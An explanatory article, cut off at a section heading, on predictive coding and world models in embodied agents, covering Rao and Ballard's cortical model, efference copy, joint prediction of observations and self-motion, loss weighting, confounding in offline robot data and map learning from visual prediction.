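# Predictive Coding and World Models in Embodied Agents: Learning by Predicting Observations and Self-Motion Together

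## What predictive coding, world models and self-motion mean

An embodied agent is anything that senses its surroundings through a body it can move, such as an animal, a robot or a simulated explorer in a video game. Such an agent can learn about its surroundings without a teacher by predicting what it will sense next and how it will move, then correcting the predictions that turn out wrong. Neuroscientists study this idea under the name predictive coding. Machine-learning researchers and roboticists also use the term "predictive coding", often with a different meaning, alongside "world model".

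A four-legged robot walks down an office corridor with a camera on its front. Ten times a second, the camera delivers a picture showing grey carpet, a row of doors and a fire extinguisher on the left wall. Between pictures, the controller sends commands to the leg motors and the body moves forward about five centimetres. Most of the next picture is therefore predictable. The doors will slide outward toward the edges of the frame, and the extinguisher will grow a little and eventually drop out on the left. When the robot turns right at the corner, the scene will sweep leftward. The robot has to guess what lies around the corner on its first visit, but hardly has to guess by its tenth. Its own movement is also predictable, though imperfectly, because its feet slip on the polished floor near the lift.

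An observation is whatever the agent senses at one moment, such as a picture. Joint sensors supply another kind of observation, proprioception, which is the sense of one's own joint positions and body movement. An action is the command sent to the motors, and self-motion is the movement that follows. Engineers write self-motion as a velocity, a change of pose (position and heading), or a set of joint positions. A series of these movements is a trajectory. Action and self-motion usually agree, but they differ when a foot slips or somebody carries the robot.

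The robot's camera cannot see behind the robot or through closed doors, so no single observation covers the building. This is called partial observability. Different places can also look the same, which is called perceptual aliasing. The third floor may have the same carpet and doors as the second, and studying the current picture more closely will not show which floor the robot is on. In *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation of cognitive maps*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a simulated test of this problem, with two visually identical rooms that partly overlap and two doors in the overlap that lead to different rooms. An agent's best evidence about which room it is in is how it got there, so it needs a memory. In a neural network, this memory is a latent state, an internal vector of numbers that summarises what the agent has sensed so far.

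A world model is a learned model that predicts how the agent's situation will change. Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues (2023), in their survey *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics*, break it into three probability distributions. Write $x_t$ for the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $z_t$ for the latent state, and read $p(A \mid B)$ as the probability of $A$ given $B$:

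$$\text{transition: } p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad \text{generation: } p(x_t \mid z_t) \qquad \text{inference: } q(z_t \mid x_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$$

The transition predicts the likely new state after an action. If the robot stood at the corner and turned right, it probably now faces the east wing. Generation predicts the picture to expect from that state. Inference estimates the state from every picture and command so far. Training pushes the model toward states from which it can reproduce the observations, and it also penalises any gap between the state the transition predicted and the state inferred after the new picture arrives. Taniguchi and colleagues stress that the model describes the world from the robot's own point of view, unlike a floor plan drawn from above, and that it can cover the robot's own body as well as the building.

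*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter definition of a world model: latent states of the environment, plus a transition model that depends on the agent's actions. By that definition, a network that predicts video frames from earlier frames alone is only part of a world model, because its predictions don't take the agent's actions into account. The paper also notes that people use the term more loosely, for anything from graphics engines to planning systems.

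The transition on its own is a forward model. Miall and Wolpert's *Forward models for physiological motor control* defines the term for the nervous system as a model that predicts the next state of the motor system from its current state and the motor command. An inverse model infers the movement from the observations before and after it. This is difficult because several movements can produce the same result. For example, a robot can pass a pillar in a corridor on the left or the right and reach the same spot beyond it. A network trained on examples of both by minimising squared error will output the average of the two movements, which would take the robot into the pillar.

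Path integration means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. A robot that leaves its charging dock and drives ten metres east and then five metres north can work out, with its camera off, that it is about 11.2 metres from the dock. The estimate drifts because every error stays in the sum. A heading that is wrong by two degrees puts the estimate 35 centimetres off after ten metres, and the movement data alone cannot reveal the mistake. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does path integration with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and predicts the agent's future pose from past velocity commands alone.

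A cognitive map is an internal representation in which relations between states mirror relations between places, so neighbouring rooms get similar states and distant rooms get dissimilar ones. The map links an agent's position, estimated by path integration, to what its camera observes there. Some cells in the brain look like parts of such a map. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is at a particular spot, and grid cells in the nearby entorhinal cortex fire at many spots that form a hexagonal lattice. Pezzulo and colleagues describe the grid-cell system as an internal reference frame that the animal updates through path integration as it moves.

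### Predictive coding as a theory of brain circuits

The phrase "predictive coding" predates both of its present meanings. The earliest work that *Bio-Inspired Artificial Neural Networks based on Predictive Coding* (2025) cites is a 1955 paper of that name by Elias, in a journal of information theory. In engineering, the purpose of predictive coding is to send less data. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so a sender can predict each pixel from its neighbours and transmit only the difference.

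In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned the idea into a model of the visual cortex. They wanted to explain why some neurons in cats and monkeys respond strongly to a short line within the patch of the visual field they cover, but weakly when the line extends beyond that patch. They proposed that these neurons signal prediction errors, and that a long line produces a smaller error because it is easier to predict than a short one.

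The model is a stack of levels. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and sends its prediction down, and the level below sends back the prediction error. For one level, let $I$ be the input, $r$ the level's activity (its current state), $U$ its connection weights, $f$ a fixed function, and $r_{td}$ the prediction of $r$ from the level above.

$$\text{prediction: } \hat{I} = f(Ur)$$

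$$\text{errors: } e = I - f(Ur), \qquad e_{td} = r - r_{td}$$

$$\text{state update: } \Delta r = k_1\left[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,U^{\top}(f' \odot e) - \frac{1}{\sigma_{td}^2}\,e_{td}\right]$$

$$\text{weight update: } \Delta U = \frac{k_2}{\sigma^2}\,(f' \odot e)\,r^{\top}$$

Here $k_1$ and $k_2$ set the step sizes, $f'$ is the slope of $f$, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The full model adds a decay term to each update, which keeps activities and weights small. The state update moves $r$ toward a value that explains the input better and toward the value that the level above predicted. The variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_{td}^2$ set the relative strength of these two influences. If the input is noisy, as in a dark corridor, $\sigma^2$ is large and $r$ depends more on the prediction from above. Both updates are gradient descent steps on the sum of the squared errors, each divided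 by its variance.

Suppose every quantity is a single number. The input is a brightness of 2, and the weight, the state and the prediction from above all start at 1. The function $f$ leaves its input unchanged, both variances are 1, and $k_1$ is 0.25. The level predicts a brightness of 1, so the input error is 1. The state matches the prediction from above, so the first update adds 0.25 × (1 − 0) = 0.25 to the state. The input error is now 0.75, but the state is 0.25 away from the prediction from above, so the second update adds only 0.25 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.125.

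| | State $r$ | Prediction $Ur$ | Error against input | Error against level above | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| After first update | 1.250 | 1.250 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| After second update | 1.375 | 1.375 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.531 |

Further updates bring the state to rest at 1.5, halfway between the two values it is pulled toward, with an error of 0.5 on each side. The weight changes only after the state has settled. With $k_2$ at 0.1, it grows by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.075, and the same state now predicts 1.61 instead of 1.5. The level will therefore start from a slightly better model the next time it receives this input. *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (Stenlund, 2025) describes this pattern as fast inference and slow learning.

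Rao and Ballard trained a three-level network of this kind on patches of five natural photographs and then showed it bars of different lengths. Of the 32 error-signalling units they examined, 28 lost more than half of their peak response as the bar grew longer. When they cut the feedback from the second level, only five still lost that much. In photographs, a bar in one patch usually continues into the next, so the second level had learned to predict long bars well and short ones badly.

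Predictive coding appeals to neuroscientists partly because of its locality. Stenlund points out that the weight update depends only on the activity on one side of a connection and the error on the other, both present at the synapse. The state update is less local, because a neuron needs a weighted sum of errors from many neurons in the layer below, and the weights in that sum must match those that carry the predictions down.

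In Rao and Ballard's model, the higher level predicts the lower level's current activity, not its future activity. They described an extension in which a level also predicts its own next state, but left it out of the simulations because their photographs were static.

### Predictive coding as a learning principle

The other sense of the term keeps the forecast and drops the circuit. Train a model to predict its next sensory input from past ones, correct it by the error, and use whatever learning rule works. Gornet and Thomson (2023), in *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, use the phrase this way. Their agent walks around a landscape in the video game Minecraft, and their network receives the images so far and outputs the next one. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted image $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ and the real one:

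$$L = \sum_t \lVert x_{t+1} - \hat{x}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The network learns by backpropagation, the standard method of modern machine learning. It runs forward once, from the input layer to the output. The algorithm then computes the error at the output and works backward, calculating each layer's error from the error of the layer after it. It changes each weight in proportion to the error at one end and the activity at the other, a step that looks almost the same as Rao and Ballard's weight update. *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek, 2024) explains that the two methods differ in where the errors come from. In the circuit theory, every layer has a prediction to compare with its own activity, so its error is available immediately, whereas backpropagation has a target only at the output and must compute the other layers' errors backward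 from there.

Van Zwol and colleagues warn that "predictive coding network" can also mean a network that learns by backpropagation but borrows some of the circuit theory's architecture, such as separate top-down and bottom-up pathways. Gornet and Thomson's network borrows less of that architecture. It consists of a conventional image encoder, an attention layer that combines past images, and a matching decoder, and it is trained by backpropagation, according to a footnote in their paper.

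Most machine-learning work on prediction in embodied agents follows the learning principle, including the systems of Yu and colleagues and of Fang and colleagues. This weakens any claim that the systems resemble brains. Fang and colleagues call their framework biologically plausible, and units in their path-integrating network develop hexagonal firing patterns like those of grid cells. That result shows that learning to predict one's own movement can produce such a code, but not that brains arrive at it in the same way. Pezzulo and colleagues list backpropagation among the techniques that may not carry over to biology. Yu and colleagues are more cautious. They model the neurons of their path integrator on CA3, a region of the hippocampus, but state that they do not take CA3 to be where animals integrate paths.

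*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) reports that circuit-style networks closely approximate backpropagation in certain limits, but van Zwol and colleagues describe a difference with observable effects. In the circuit theory, neural activity changes first and the weights follow, and this order accounts for patterns in human and animal learning experiments that backpropagation cannot explain. A network that learns by backpropagation can therefore be good evidence about what a prediction objective is enough to produce, for instance whether it yields a map of a Minecraft landscape, but weak evidence about how neurons do so.

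### Where the idea came from, and why movement matters

Both meanings trace back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed in 1867 that perception is a kind of unconscious inference. According to Stenlund, Helmholtz's theory already covered movement, with the brain predicting how planned actions will affect what it senses. The eyes jump about three times a second, according to *Visual Stability and the Motion Aftereffect*, and each jump slides the whole image across the retina as if the room had moved, yet the room looks still. To explain this, Helmholtz suggested that the brain subtracts an internal reference signal from the motion on the retina.

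*A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes how two groups independently found evidence for such a signal in 1950. Flies have a reflex that turns them to follow a moving scene. When a fly chooses to turn left, the scene sweeps right, yet the reflex does not pull the fly back. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the horizontal flow of the scene. Once the fly began to turn in either direction, it kept circling. The rotation would have made no difference if the brain simply switched the reflex off during voluntary movement. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded that the motor centre sends the sensory system a copy of its command, which they called an efference copy, and that this copy cancels the expected flow. If a normal turn produces a flow of +10, the copy cancels +10 and the reflex receives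 nothing. With the head rotated, the flow is −10, the copy still cancels +10, and the reflex receives −20. The reflex then turns the fly further in the same direction, which produces more flow.

Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt called the input that an animal causes by its own movement reafference, and the input from events outside it exafference. Roger Sperry found that a fish with one rotated eye swam in circles, and that it stopped when he removed the part of the midbrain that received input from that eye. He called the signal involved corollary discharge, a term that now overlaps with von Holst and Mittelstaedt's "efference copy". Many researchers prefer Sperry's term because the signals start at many levels of the motor system and are not always literal copies of a command (Whitford and Ford, 2026, *A primer on corollary discharges*). The signals also carry specific content. People's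 auditory cortex responds less to their own voice as they speak than to a recording of it, and the reduction disappears if the experimenter distorts the sound on its way to the ear.

A motor command is in a different form from a picture or a sound, so the brain needs a forward model to translate the command into predicted sensory input before it can subtract one from the other. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan included this in a list of uses for forward models in the 1990s, but they listed it after another use, which is guiding fast movements. Sensory feedback arrives too late for that, whereas a predicted outcome is available at once. Evidence that people have such models came from *An internal model for sensorimotor integration* (1995), in which participants moved a hand in the dark, under forces imposed by the experimenters, and then estimated where it was. The way their errors built up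 fitted a system that simulates the movement as it happens.

Engineers came to forward models through control problems. *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning* (Jordan and Rumelhart, 1991) used a learned model to train a controller whose actions affect the desired outcome through an unknown system. This method also deals with the pillar, because the forward model predicts where each candidate command leads. The controller can therefore be trained on the outcomes of its commands and settle on one workable route instead of averaging the routes in the data.

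The same reasoning applies to the robot's camera. Suppose its field of view is 90 degrees across and its picture is 900 pixels wide. A ten-degree turn shifts the scene by roughly 100 pixels, so nearly every pixel may change although nothing in the building has moved. At a junction where the robot could turn either way, a predictor that has no information about movement and minimises squared error will produce a blur of both corridors. Given the movement, most of the change follows from the geometry, and the interesting changes remain, such as a door opening or a colleague stepping out of an office.

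Self-caused input is also useful to an agent. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* argues that it is a central ingredient of perception, and objects that the history of efference copy has encouraged people to treat it only as noise to subtract. When the robot steps sideways, for example, the near door frame shifts much further across the picture than the far wall, and the robot can use the difference to work out how far away each one is. A camera bolted to the wall would not get this information.

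## How the joint objective is set up

A model that predicts an agent's next observation and its next movement together learns a joint probability distribution. Write $h$ for everything the agent has sensed and done so far, $m$ for its next movement and $x'$ for the observation that follows. The chain rule of probability splits the joint distribution into a product in two ways:

$$p(x', m \mid h) = \underbrace{p(m \mid h)}_{\text{motion forecast}}\;\underbrace{p(x' \mid m, h)}_{\text{forward model}} = \underbrace{p(x' \mid h)}_{\text{observation forecast}}\;\underbrace{p(m \mid x', h)}_{\text{inverse model}}$$

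A robot that uses the first product chooses a movement and then predicts the resulting view, while one that uses the second predicts a view and then works out which movement leads there. Robot datasets usually record commands, so $m$ is an action in most of the systems below, and a slipping foot causes prediction error in the forward model.

The two products are mathematically equal, but a network only approximates each factor, and each factor can be trained on different data. Video with no record of movement is enough to train the observation forecast. The inverse model needs recorded movements, though they need not be skilful. In *From World Models to World Action Models*, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) count this separate training as a practical advantage of the second route, which they call imagine-then-execute. The drawback is that errors in the imagined images carry over into the movements.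 *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) gives LingBot-VA as an example of the second route and Cosmos-Policy as an example of a network that generates images and actions at once.

*OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction orders within a single architecture. One version was trained to predict video first, one to predict actions first, one to predict both at once, and one to predict each without access to the other's future. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, they succeeded in 98.6%, 96.8%, 97.6% and 98.0% of trials, respectively. Scores this close to 100% give little evidence about which order is better on harder tasks.

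### A T-junction

Suppose a robot reaches a T-junction where, in its records, it turned left half the time and right half the time. After a left turn it faces a black wall, coded 0, and after a right turn a white wall, coded 1. A predictor that sees only the history and minimises squared error has to output a single brightness $b$, with expected error

$$\tfrac{1}{2}b^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)^2$$

The expected squared error is smallest at $b = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. Without knowing the turn, the predictor therefore does best by predicting a grey wall that does not exist. Once it knows the turn, it can predict the correct value, 0 or 1, with zero error.

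The future as a whole is no more predictable than before. Two equally likely outcomes amount to one bit of uncertainty, and the chain rule holds for uncertainty too. Writing $H$ for uncertainty in bits:

$$H(x', m \mid h) = \underbrace{H(m \mid h)}_{1} + \underbrace{H(x' \mid m, h)}_{0} = 1$$

Joint prediction moves the uncertainty about which of two ways the robot will turn from the image prediction to the motion prediction. This helps because the robot chooses its own turn, so it can resolve that uncertainty when it acts. However, a motion predictor trained with squared error averages the two turns, as it would average the two ways around the pillar, and steers the robot straight into the wall. Many recent systems therefore use generative models, which sample one of the possible turns.

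A network can have two targets and still fail to model how they depend on each other. If it predicts the turn and the wall separately from the same history, it gives a probability of 0.25 to each of the four combinations, including a left turn followed by a white wall, which never happens. Its uncertainty is two bits instead of one. The version of OpenWAM without access between the two futures has this limitation, yet it succeeded in 98% of trials. On LIBERO the robot is given an instruction for what to do, so modeling the dependence may remove little additional uncertainty.

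### One network, several models

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Model for Robot Learning* that the factors in the two products are all ways of querying one joint distribution, although they look like different kinds of model and researchers have often trained them separately. Averaging over the future pictures gives a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and fixing the actions gives a forward model. A network that worked whichever variables were hidden or supplied would therefore do all of these jobs.

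In *Unified World Models*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built such a network using diffusion. In training, a diffusion model receives data mixed with random noise, at a level from 0 (clean) to $T$ (pure noise), and learns to predict the noise. To generate something new, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in small steps. Different starting noise can lead to different results, so at the T-junction the model can produce a left turn on one run and a right turn on the next.

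If the movement and the picture share one noise level, the network learns only to generate both together. Zhu and colleagues gave each its own level and drew the two levels independently for every training example. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w_m \lVert \hat\epsilon_m - \epsilon_m \rVert^2 + w_x \lVert \hat\epsilon_x - \epsilon_x \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $\epsilon_m$ and $\epsilon_x$ are the noise mixed into the movement and the next picture, the hats mark the network's estimates, and $w_m$ and $w_x$ are weights. The network also receives the current observation and both noise levels.

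Setting a variable's noise level to $T$ hides it from the network, and setting the level to 0 gives the network its exact value. At the T-junction, if the next picture is pure noise, the network has only the history to use and is equally likely to turn left or right. If the next picture is a clean white wall, the turn must have been to the right. At noise levels in between, a faint trace of white makes a right turn more likely but not certain.

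| Use | Movement | Next observation | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | generated | hidden (level $T$) | $p(m \mid h)$ |
| Video prediction | hidden (level $T$) | generated | $p(x' \mid h)$ |
| Forward model | supplied (level 0) | generated | $p(x' \mid m, h)$ |
| Inverse model | generated | supplied (level 0) | $p(m \mid x', h)$ |
| Joint generation | generated | generated | $p(x', m \mid h)$ |

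Zhu and colleagues describe the first four uses. *Motus* (2025) presents a later model that runs in all five.

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A frozen autoencoder first compresses each 224 × 224 colour picture into a 28 × 28 grid with four numbers per cell, and diffusion runs on this grid. Patches of the grid enter the transformer alongside a block of 16 future actions. Zhu and colleagues also added eight spare slots that produce no output. These improved results, perhaps because information from pictures and actions can be combined there. The robot carries out the first eight actions before the network predicts again. When the network runs as a policy, random noise fills the picture slots, so it can choose actions without generating video.

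The same technique lets the network learn from video without action labels. Zhu and colleagues set the action's noise level to $T$ and fill in the missing actions with random noise, so the image term of the loss trains the network to predict observations.

One test showed that the modes behave differently. Zhu and colleagues reset a simulator to the start of a recorded trajectory and used the inverse model to infer the actions from the recorded future pictures. Within the length of the recording, the inverse model completed 65% of trials on one task and 55% on another, while the policy mode completed 47% and 26%. The policy mode reached 100% and 97% when it had 1,000 steps, so it could do the tasks but didn't follow the recorded trajectory. The forward model was less reliable, and its pictures often contained artefacts that could mislead a planner.

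Zhu and colleagues' comparison with PAD, an earlier model with a single shared noise level, is weak evidence for separate noise levels. PAD stacked bowls successfully in 8% of trials and their model in 86%, but they attribute much of the gap to how PAD takes in the current image.

How often to hide each variable is also a design choice. *Unified World Models* draws the noise levels uniformly, so few training examples contain a nearly clean action. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) instead directly sets the mixture of examples whose actions are all clean, partly clean or all noisy. In its controlled simulations, training on forward prediction improved the policy, and training on action generation improved forward prediction. Moderate changes to the mixture did little harm, but a large shift toward clean actions made the policy generalise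 less well.

### Weighing the two errors

The loss above leaves open how much an error in movement should count against an error in the picture. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, derived an answer for networks that interpret street scenes, and the same derivation works here. Assume that each number in the picture has a Gaussian error with variance $\sigma_x^2$, and that each number in the movement has one with variance $\sigma_m^2$. If the picture has $D_x$ numbers and the movement has $D_m$, the negative log-likelihood is

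$$-\log p(x', m \mid h) = \frac{\lVert x' - \hat{x}' \rVert^2}{2\sigma_x^2} + \frac{\lVert m - \hat{m} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_m^2} + D_x \log \sigma_x + D_m \log \sigma_m + \text{constant}$$

With the variances fixed, the logarithms don't affect training. Multiplying through by $2\sigma_x^2$ gives

$$L = \lVert x' - \hat{x}' \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert m - \hat{m} \rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_m^2}$$

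The weight on the motion error is the ratio of the observation variance to the motion variance, so the more precisely the network can predict motion, the more a given motion error counts. Variances set the balance the same way in Rao and Ballard's model of the visual cortex.

If the picture forecast is typically off by 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the motion forecast by 0.01 metres, then $\lambda$ is 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100. Switching from metres to centimetres makes the squared motion errors 10,000 times larger and reduces $\lambda$ to 0.01, so the balance between the two terms stays the same. The variances can also be learned. Kendall and colleagues trained them along with the network, using the logarithm terms to stop it from assigning high variance to everything.

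The Gaussian weight puts the errors in each number on the same scale, but the picture still has far more numbers than the motion. A 64 × 64 colour image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, 4,096 times as many as the three for movement on a flat floor (forward, sideways and turning). If every number has an error of the same size and the loss adds them up, the motion term makes up 3 / 12,291 of the total, or about 0.02%. In the example with metres, the picture errors sum to 122.88 and the motion errors to 0.0003. Multiplying the motion errors by 100 gives 0.03, which is again about 0.02% of the total.

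Averaging each term over the values it predicts removes this factor of 4,096. This is reasonable because the derivation wrongly treats every pixel as separate evidence. If the network places a wall one pixel too far to the left, the pixels all along its edge are wrong together, so the count of 12,288 exaggerates how much evidence an image provides.

In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when the loss on a large target far outweighs the loss on a small one. They studied Dreamer, a world model that predicts pictures and also a reward, the single number that scores the agent's progress. The reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than the picture loss. When they multiplied it by 10 or 100, the agent learned three simulated robot tasks from far less experience. In one of the tasks, pulling up a lever, the model with the default weight had learned a false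 link between the arm's motion and the lever's, and so mispredicted what the lever would do. Dropping the picture loss also gave poor results. The study tested reward rather than movement, but both are small targets compared with a picture.

Ma and colleagues object that, as noted above, Kendall's method treats one pixel as equal to the whole reward. They instead divide each loss by a learned estimate of its overall size, with a correction that keeps very small losses from getting extremely large weights. On visual robot tasks, this improved Dreamer's performance by 10 to 69 percentage points. It made little difference in environments with plain backgrounds and large objects, where the picture loss had not been overwhelming the other losses much.

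Diffusion avoids part of the problem of weighting the observation and motion terms. Its targets are random noise with a variance of one, whether the data measure distance or brightness, and Zhu and colleagues set both weights to 1.0. The two terms still have different numbers of targets, which matters unless the loss averages each term over its targets.

### Movement as input, target or constraint

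Models in this literature use self-motion in several ways, which give them different abilities. Some take movement as an input and predict the resulting image. Dreamer works this way, and its loss has no motion term. Such a model can predict what the agent would see if it turned right, but it doesn't output movements, so a planner or a separate policy has to supply them.

When movement is a prediction target, the network has to output it and the loss penalises its errors. Zhang and colleagues use the term world action model for a policy that couples its choice of actions to a prediction of future observations. This coupling may apply mostly during training. Hou and colleagues, for instance, list Fast-WAM as a model that learns from video but skips video generation when the robot acts.

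Movement can also act as a constraint on the latent state $z$. Let $g(z)$ be the position that a small part of the network reads from that state, and let $m_t$ be the displacement between two steps, measured along fixed directions. One possible penalty is

$$\lVert g(z_{t+1}) - g(z_t) - m_t \rVert^2$$

If the robot walks two metres forward and two metres back, the displacements cancel, so the penalty pushes the network to place the start and end at the same position. The path-integration loss of Yu, Sun and colleagues constrains a map of this general kind.

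At the T-junction, using movement as an input removes the picture error of 0.25. Using it as a target adds a motion term that contains the missing bit. Using it as a constraint does neither, because the network still can't tell which way the robot will go. After the turn, though, the constraint helps the network keep track of which corridor the robot is in, even if the two look identical.

Training data may also lack recorded actions. *Unified World Models* masks them. *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (2025) uses an inverse model that needs no action labels to infer a substitute action from the next observation, and it trains on labelled and unlabelled trajectories with one objective. The substitute can encode anything that helps explain the change between two images, so it may capture a colleague opening a door as well as the robot's own movement.

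### Whose movements the model learns

The motion forecast $p(m \mid h)$ describes the habits of whoever controlled the robot during data collection. Suppose the records show right turns 90% of the time at the T-junction. The observation-only predictor now outputs 0.9 with an error of 0.09, and the uncertainty falls from one bit to about 0.47 bits. These changes come only from the driver, since the walls and the forward model are the same as before.

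When some of the drivers are bad, it makes sense to train the forward model on every run and the motion forecast only on the expert's runs. Suppose the charging dock is on the right, an expert always turns right, and a lost driver turns right only half the time. A robot whose motion forecast is trained on equal amounts of data from both will turn right 75% of the time and miss the dock on the other quarter of its runs. But the lost driver's runs are the only ones that show the left-hand corridor, so the forward model can learn about that corridor only from them.

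Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LDA-1B*, trained a model on more than 30,000 hours of robot and human data. They used high-quality demonstrations to train every objective, lower-quality trajectories to train only the dynamics and the forecasts of future observations, and about 10,000 hours of human video without action labels to train only the forecasts. When they adapted the model to new tasks, including 30% low-quality trajectories improved its performance by 10%, but the same data lowered the performance of the methods they compared it with.

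Data from good drivers poses a different problem because it rarely shows what happens when someone acts differently. In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) retrained only the next-state predictor of an existing world model on three datasets of 100,000 interactions each. One dataset came from an expert policy, one from the same expert with random noise added to its actions, and one from a uniform sweep of the workspace. They then changed actions slightly in a simulator and compared the predicted effects with the simulated ones. The expert and noisy-expert models predicted the next state about equally well, but the noisy-expert model predicted the effects of changed actions about 16% more accurately than the expert model when pushing a cube and 48% more accurately when inserting a peg. The model trained on the uniform sweep did worst on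 both measures, probably because its data was spread too thinly. The experiment covered only these two tasks, but it shows that a model with low prediction error on expert data can still predict the effects of actions poorly.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues found a larger effect by restoring a simulator to a saved state and running alternative actions from it. They gave a forward model one of 16 action sequences and checked whether its predicted video came closest to the outcome of that sequence, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The model passed 21.1% of the time when trained on demonstrations alone and 71.3% when trained on the alternative actions, though its pixel error fell by only about a third. Pixel error is an insensitive measure of whether a model predicts the effects of actions, because most of a picture stays the same whatever the arm does.

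Their inverse models also improved. Yu, Yuan and colleagues paired a frozen inverse model with a video predictor adapted to each of four new tasks. The inverse model received only the current situation and the predicted pictures. Its average success rate was 21.5% when trained on demonstrations alone and 84.0% when also trained on the alternative actions. A version that also received the instruction and earlier history improved only from 44.5% to 47.0%. It may have inferred the action from the task rather than from the pictures.

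Even plentiful data can mislead a model about cause and effect. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal chance. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5 and running away earns 0. Suppose the agent that collected the data could see which bear it had met, and hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies. A model that receives the actions but not which bear it was learns that hugs earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 on average, but an agent that decides on a hug in advance would earn 0.25. If staying at home earns 0.6, a planner that relies on this model will go to the forest, where even an agent that looks before it hugs earns only 0.5 on average.

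The model has learned $p(r \mid \text{hug})$, the reward $r$ that accompanied hugs in the data. Planning needs $p(r \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{hug}))$, the reward that follows if the agent hugs whatever it meets. The two differ whenever the policy that collected the data used information that the model lacks. This could easily happen to the corridor robot if, for example, a human operator can see through a side window whether the fire door on the right is open, and turns right only when it is. Every right turn in the data then leads to an open door, so a forward model that has only the robot's camera will predict an open door after every right turn, as if the turn had opened it.

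A model that conditions on every observation the policy used doesn't have this problem, which is a reason to predict observations as well as movements. For models that leave observations out, Rezende and colleagues propose a fix that takes less computation, which is to give the model a variable that lies between the agent's internal state and its action. Engineers can do this for an agent they built but not for a human operator. According to *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024), the two probabilities can differ only when an agent learns offline, from data another policy collected, in an environment it can't fully observe. Learning robot control from human demonstrations often meets these conditions.

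Running alternative actions from a saved state breaks the link, provided the choice of action doesn't depend on anything hidden from the model. A physical robot can't return to exactly the same state, but it can occasionally choose its action at random at the junction. Rezende and colleagues doubt that acting at random is a general remedy, because an agent that ignores what it sees needs an enormous amount of data before it reaches the situations worth learning about.

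## How predicting observations alone can produce a map

An agent can use a record of its own movements to build a map, but it may not need that record. Gornet and Thomson trained their Minecraft network on pictures alone, without commands, speeds or positions, so it learned only the observation forecast in the chain rule. They found that its latent states still came to reflect where the agent was and how far apart places were.

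One reason to expect prediction alone to produce a map is that agents cannot jump from one place to another. *Predictive Coding for Cognitive Mapping* (Gornet, 2027) expresses this as a bound on distance. An agent that moves at most one step per unit of time can be at most ten steps away after ten units. The corridor robot advances five centimetres between pictures, so it is at most half a metre away after ten pictures. Pictures close together in time therefore come from nearby places. Pictures from nearby places can still be far apart in time, because a robot that has travelled around the building for ten minutes may be back at its dock. A good map has to represent the start and end of that trip as the same place.

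### From predicting pictures to tracking position

Gornet and Thomson start with a mathematical argument. Let $s_t$ be the agent's pose at step $t$, which the network never receives. If each picture depends only on the current pose, and each pose only on the one before, the forecast of the next picture is an average over every path the agent could have taken:

$$p(x_{k+1} \mid x_{0:k}) = \int \underbrace{p(s_{0:k} \mid x_{0:k})}_{\text{encode the path}}\;\underbrace{p(s_{k+1} \mid s_k)}_{\text{step the position}}\;\underbrace{p(x_{k+1} \mid s_{k+1})}_{\text{decode the picture}}\;ds_{0:k+1}$$

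Following the formula means estimating the agent's path from the pictures so far, moving one step beyond its end, and working out what the agent would see there.

One of the paper's test environments is a ring of five rooms, which are red, green, red, blue and yellow in clockwise order. The two red rooms look identical. Suppose the agent only walks clockwise, and at each step it moves to the next room with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put. If it has seen a single red picture, it is equally likely to be in either red room, so the next picture will be red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.4 and blue with probability 0.4. If it saw green just before red, it must be in the red room next to the blue one, and the forecast becomes red with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.8. This better forecast depends on the agent's pose, which is never given as an input.

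The derivation shows that a map is enough to produce good forecasts, but not that a network needs one. In the Minecraft experiment, the agent usually takes 20 pictures a second, so nearly everything in the next picture is already in the last one. A network could predict the next picture well by shifting each tree a little outward, without a map of the forest.

### The Minecraft landscape

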